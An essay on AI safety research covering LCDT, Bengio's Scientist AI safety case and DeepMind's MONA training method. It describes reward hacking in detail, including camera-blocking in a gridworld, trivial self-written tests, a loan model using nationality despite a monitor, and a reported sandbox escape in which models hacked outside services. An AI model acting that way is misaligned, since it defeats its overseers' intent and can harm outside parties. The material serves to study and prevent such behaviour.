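### What the cuts cost

An LCDT agent would never ask a person to open a door, because the request could work only by affecting the person's decision, and the agent assumes its actions have no such effect. For the same reason, it is indifferent between all its actions if its reward depends on a human's judgment of them. These limitations rule out most of the work that companies want from agents.

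LCDT's cuts also depend on labelling every agent correctly. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells and labels none of them as an agent, LCDT permits deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger suggested training the system to copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, so that it would err toward making too many cuts.

An LCDT agent can still make long plans if they don't work by influencing another agent's decisions. It could begin building a factory today if, under its fixed prior, it would probably continue tomorrow. A prior under which it would do nothing from tomorrow on would prevent this, but a reader pointed out that such a prior would also discourage the agent from thinking a problem through in several stages.

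Joe Collman raised a deeper objection in a comment on the proposal. Suppose a man is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it, which its prior gives a 10 percent chance. The agent must then assume that, even after the fire, the man has a 90 percent chance of still being able to steer the kite left or right. Either the agent concludes that burning the kite does nothing, or its model contains a kite that no longer exists and a man who is probably still flying it. The agent could still calculate an answer, but it would be using an incoherent model of the world.

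Hubinger accepted this but replied that the nonsense appears only when the agent makes a decision and does not damage what it has learned. Collman then asked about side effects. The agent might do people great harm for a tiny gain, or delete its own program to free disk space because it assumes its future self will act the same regardless. Hubinger answered that such an agent would do these things in training too, where developers could correct it. That is a reasonable defence against hidden misbehaviour, but the agent could be hard to correct if it ignores most of its effects on people.

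### Imitating a wiser human

Hubinger mainly hoped to use LCDT for imitation, which does not require the agent to influence anyone. His usual target was HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. No computer could run this directly, but a model might predict the person's final answer. An LCDT agent would try to match that answer and would have no incentive to make the person easier to predict.

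Collman also warned that a good simulation of a person may itself count as an agent, in which case LCDT would stop the system from judging how changes to its own simulation affect the result. Hubinger called this a real concern. His *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) still made a theory of safe imitators the first step of a broader plan, though he doubted that the final theory would look much like LCDT.

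In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky objected that the difficulty comes from the task itself. If people want the AI to design microscopic machines that act on the world for days, someone or something has to work out what those machines will do over that time, even if each component of the AI looks only a moment ahead. Hubinger agreed that the system would reason about distant consequences, but replied that its goal would be to produce the action that HCH would produce, so it would have no motive to deceive anyone along the way.

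A reader guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that the long-range planning had only moved into HCH, which would then be the dangerous part or, more probably, the part too weak for the job. Another reader argued that a rough imitation would lose the planning that made HCH useful, while an exact one would copy any deception along with the planning. Hubinger said that the point about exact imitation was obviously true and that developers should therefore imitate something that would not deceive them. He also agreed that HCH was probably not capable enough and proposed stronger targets, such as the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgment with the evidence.

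The critics were right that imitation alone does not make an AI safe. Hubinger claimed only that a myopic imitator would add no deception of its own to whatever it copies. How useful this is depends on finding a target that is both safe and powerful. Hubinger thought that several such targets existed and that a myopic system could safely pursue them, but one critic replied that his examples only pushed the problem back a step.

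### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, has proposed a system that would estimate what is true instead of imitating a person. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal safety case for this system, which they call Scientist AI. They attribute hidden goals in current models both to learning to imitate human text, which can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and to rewarding answers that people like, which can teach a model to seek approval.

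The first change is to label the data before training. Software would mark almost every sentence as a claim someone made, with its source and date. It would record a sentence as plain fact only if the sentence reported a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would become a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. During training, the system would have to explain such records, and it would always have to consider the possible explanation that the claim is true.

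Suppose the system starts with a 50 percent probability that a drug is safe. Suppose also that reviewers call a drug safe 90 percent of the time when it is safe and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. One favourable review raises the probability to 75 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 90 percent. If the second reviewer copied the first, the probability stays at 75 percent. A model trained to imitate text would learn from both reviews that people write that the drug is safe.

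Bengio and colleagues define the training target as a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs P₀ once the system has taken account of a fixed dataset D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Here y is the statement being evaluated and x is the context. The predictor can be wrong if the data are poor, but its answer is supposed to depend only on the evidence. Earlier proposals would have asked an ordinary language model what some well-informed author would write. With Scientist AI, a user could ask whether the statement is true.

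### Consequence invariance

The second change is in what training rewards. Suppose a predictor publishes a 90 percent chance that a bank will fail, and the bank's customers read the forecast and withdraw their money. The bank then fails, so the forecast looks accurate. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, it would favour predictors that cause bank failures.

Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a predictor for what its predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues would fix the dataset before training, so that no later event could change the predictor's score. Developers would also not be allowed to choose between versions of the predictor based on their results after release. The bank's failure could be included in a later predictor's dataset, but only as one more event to explain.

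The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. In the bank example, publishing a 5 percent chance of a run might keep customers calm, and publishing a 90 percent chance might start a run, so either forecast could turn out to be accurate. Separate code, which people can audit, would choose between them and could be written to choose the safer one.

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past alone and keeps every prior probability the same, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves left or right at random, where published forecasts can influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because its mirror image would steer towards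 −5 and the two must be identical. It could still steer towards 0, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. The researchers concede that the property is hard to test from outside.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the system would use the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. It would convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it raised the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1 to 2 percent, a log-odds increase of about 0.70. It would release one that raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, an increase of about 0.10.

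The guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they imagine sorting randomly initialized, untrained predictors into bands with similar error on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines if we assume C, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both numbers are small.

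The argument about R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers say the figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence.

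The real share could be much larger, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. The researchers reply that such a belief would usually conflict with other evidence in the dataset, and that training would penalize the conflict. That is plausible for flattery, which people have written about at length, but less so for a new kind of harm that barely appears in the data.

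They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences and so could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But training favours accuracy, and a predictor needs a detailed model of scheming to forecast what schemers will do. Nobody knows whether that makes dangerous predictors more common among accurate ones. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

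A simpler result does not require C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the guarded system is then safe if that posterior predicts the relevant dangers. Safety depends instead on the data and on how much computation developers can use.

### Objections and omissions

One objection is that a capable predictor might develop an internal goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would either appear in the system's explanations, which are written in ordinary sentences, or produce the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. They admit that the predictor might have beliefs it cannot put into words, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

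Another objection, from Gwern, is that intelligence comes from choosing one's own experiments. The researchers would have the separate code run searches and experiments, and pass the results to the predictor as evidence. The predictor could then use new information, but it could not learn by trial and error from the effects of its own actions.

The safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor as outside its scope. The last omission matters most because there is commercial pressure to build agents. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described a planned agent version, which would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal safely, and act on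 those estimates. This closely resembles the program that Karnofsky sent to Tallinn in 2011, except that the agent would execute the action rather than report it. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can make the agent safe, but the published theorem does not cover it. He also said that someone could simply remove the guardrail.

Wiblin also reported the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The 2026 safety case lists requirements for the software that would label the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. It also requires LawZero to train the predictor from scratch, because one that began as an ordinary language model would lose the guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but building a model to rival the best would cost billions.

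Bengio replied that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. He also expects an early version to be useful for monitoring other companies' agents. A monitor would not have to match those agents at their work, so the lack of money matters less. But it would have to understand their actions well enough to predict the harm, which gets harder as the agents improve.

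## Experiments with myopic training

Hubinger wanted a myopic model because it would have no reason to deceive its developers, but his formal work did not settle how to train one. The obvious method is myopic training, which adjusts each action based only on its immediate or near-term reward. In 2020 Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated whether this would make AI safer, with Ngo doubting it and Shah defending it. They agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, in which the trained system itself does not care about the later effects of its actions.

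### Training by approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after long thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually better and 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so he drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for stopping, Arthur stops, because he still expects only 0.99 for driving.

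Christiano's main argument for safety was that such an agent would "fail gracefully". A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. But if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. However, the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, although Hugh may think about each one for hours with the help of computers and assistants. Christiano also worried that Arthur might develop goals of its own while learning to predict the ratings.

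Ngo's first argument was that an agent cannot predict approval of long-term plans without thinking about the long term. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s. For any such M, there is an ordinary reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is the weight the agent puts on reward one step later. If an action earns approval of 10, the best next action also earns 10 and γ is 0.9, the equivalent reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. An agent that learns from R over a long horizon should end up choosing the same actions as one that learns from M a single step at a time. Ngo saw little reason to expect the two agents to think differently, and Shah agreed.

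Ngo also thought that approval made the overseer's job much harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent if the reply is good. The training algorithm then gives the email some of the credit. With approval, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

Shah replied that someone has to forecast long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to grade an action. He mainly argued that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval probably won't. He mentioned a boat-racing program that learned to go in circles because this earned reward, though a person judging each move would not have approved.

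Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If its reward is the number of berries, it has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. But an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to bring in more berries will approve of both. Shah said that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo replied that an equally watchful overseer could also withhold a reward. Shah answered that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

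The underlying question was whether an overseer can approve actions without, in effect, estimating their outcomes. Shah thought she could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb and work out consequences only in unfamiliar situations. Ngo was thinking of unfamiliar situations, such as training an agent to build a rocket. The overseer would have to know which bolts the rocket will need months later, or she could not approve of making them. If she can forecast the agent's work in that much detail, she may also be open to manipulation by what she forecasts. Ngo imagined an overseer who predicts the rest of a novel to judge its opening paragraph and is swayed by propaganda planned for a later chapter.

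Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because other AI systems would debate each action in front of her. If that worked, it would answer the rocket example. His position is plausible even without such help for routine jobs, where a bad action usually looks bad in advance. Ngo's objection is stronger for the novel strategies that people would most want a very capable AI to find.

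### How MONA works

In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team with Shah as senior author developed and tested a training method based on approval. Their paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that together defeat the designer's intent. By their definition, at least two of the steps must be necessary for the high reward, so no single step is enough. An overseer who examines the steps separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

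Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task, so an early step can gain credit from a later success, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adjusts the same action to increase only

rₜ + Aₜ.

Here rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is approval, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, which she gives before seeing the results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from her. If the agent finds a trick that she does not understand, the trick's later payoff does not add to the reward for the step that set it up. Companies already train chatbots in a similar way when people rate single responses.

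The team's theorem uses the concept of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. An ordinary agent acting at step t has this incentive over the states and rewards at that step and every later one. A MONA agent has it only over the state its action immediately produces and the reward and approval for that action. The proof is short because MONA's objective leaves out later rewards.

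The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, since that would raise Aₜ. And the theorem describes only what training rewards, so an agent trained myopically could still think non-myopically.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved two results about performance. If approval equals an action's future value under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals an action's value when an expert takes over afterwards, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert, and can earn more by choosing better actions at each step than the expert would. Both results assume perfect optimization and accurate approval.

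### Blocking the camera

The simplest test, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then score with both.

Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An honest solution in 5 steps earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Blocking the camera and scoring twice in 20 steps earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. These step counts are illustrative, but the hack earns more even if it takes four times as long. A separate score, which the agent never saw, subtracted a point for the second box.

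They supplied approval by computing the best honest policy and valuing each position by how well that policy would do from there. Suppose the agent is 5 steps from an honest finish. A step in the right direction leaves it 4 steps away, a position worth 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A step towards blocking the camera might leave it 6 steps away, a position worth 0.94. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so a MONA agent compares 0.95 with 0.93, neither of which includes the second box's point, and takes the honest step.

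The researchers trained neural networks with each method ten times and averaged the results. Agents hacked in 91.5 percent of cases after ordinary training and in 0.0 percent after training with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent study, took those figures from DeepMind's released data and did not repeat the full training. The MONA agents did what the designers intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

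To test whether MONA agents avoided the hack only because they had never discovered it, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that already hacked every time. It unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as a new agent needed. They plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others looked similar. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and not just its exploration, at least in a small world with perfect approval.

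The team then varied the optimization horizon, which is how many future steps of reward count when training adjusts an action. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought them closer to the range where hacking appeared. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could be trained with a longer horizon without hacking. Developers of a real system would have to guess how many steps its shortest hack takes.

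### Tests with language models

Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the second step also counted toward the first.

For each problem in the programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was mainly the share of these tests that it passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

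After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA agents received less measured reward but did better on hidden tests of whether the code worked.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe the instruction affected what it tried during training.

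In the loan task, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that used only cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

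Across five seeds, the ordinary agent scored above that level. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, its performance fell sharply, which showed that it was using nationality despite the monitor. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change hardly affected its performance.

These experiments support part of Shah's 2020 case. Crude approval was enough. One overseer ignored test coverage, the other looked for a single fault, and neither had to work out the full consequences of the first step. But neither task needed a long or original strategy, and the second step had its own reward to learn from, so Ngo's rocket would be a much harder test.

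A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried it but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Where approval comes from

During the 2020 exchange, Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole series of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one. Ngo warned that this would bring back the problem. If the actions mislead the overseer into liking the final state, she will approve of every action that led to it, much as ordinary reinforcement learning would reward them.

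Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application and used the result as approval for the rewriting. Nationality influenced the decisions again, even though the training was still myopic and the agent could not coordinate with its later self. Ngo's warning was right in this case, and the team now advises overseers to base approval on whether a plan seems good to them and never on its observed results.

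The team describes a range of ways for the overseer to decide which actions to approve. At the safest end, she approves only actions that would help her finish the task herself, which limits the agent to plans she could carry out. The team expects it will often be better for her to estimate how useful an action is if the agent continues the task, without seeing what it does next. She could also hire better forecasters, but they might correctly predict that an action will score well without telling her that it will do so through a hack. At the other end, she runs the whole task, sees the final reward and passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

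These experiments don't show how to get good approval without much effort. The gridworld overseer had computed the best honest policy in advance, which no real overseer could do for a complicated job. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

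In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect approval. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, while DeepMind's experiment used about a million. Most settings had only one run. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate is also hard to interpret, because longer training might have raised it or brought the hacking back.

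### Limits and later developments

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in one reply. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

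The method also cannot remove goals that a model acquires elsewhere. If other training has made the model inclined to cheat, it may cheat even though MONA never rewards cheating. The model could also stumble on the first half of a hack if that half happens to earn a high immediate reward, though the team thinks this is much less dangerous than searching for hacks.

Selection between models could also bring back a long horizon. Suppose a company trains 100 stamp-collecting agents, updates each one every 10 days and every 50 days replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best. No single update accounts for more than 10 days of results, but the replacements favour agents that plan for the full 50 days. David Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that such outer loops sometimes made learners non-myopic. The ban on choosing between versions of Scientist AI based on their results addresses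 the same problem.

The expected loss in performance is clearest in Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it. In Go, failing to learn such moves has no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, an equally baffling move might be a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell whether it is.

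Because of this drawback, the team advised developers not to train 2025 systems with MONA. It recommended closer monitoring first, reasoning that people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. It made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. In ordinary training, using a weak monitor's verdicts as reward can teach an agent to evade the monitor, which the team compares to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

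Heath's gridworld study appears to be the only published follow-up experiment. Shah said the team tried more realistic settings at the start but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. He expected it to be easier now, but the main researchers had moved on to other projects.

Reward hacking has become more serious. The August 2026 essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* describes an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked outside services that might hold the answers to their task. The task was impossible because necessary files were missing. This looks like the kind of multi-step behaviour that MONA is designed to discourage, and it makes it harder to defend the 2025 advice's assumption that the stakes are low. But according to the essay, the agents discussed their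 hacks in fairly plain English while almost nobody was monitoring them. The closer monitoring that the team recommended might therefore have caught them.
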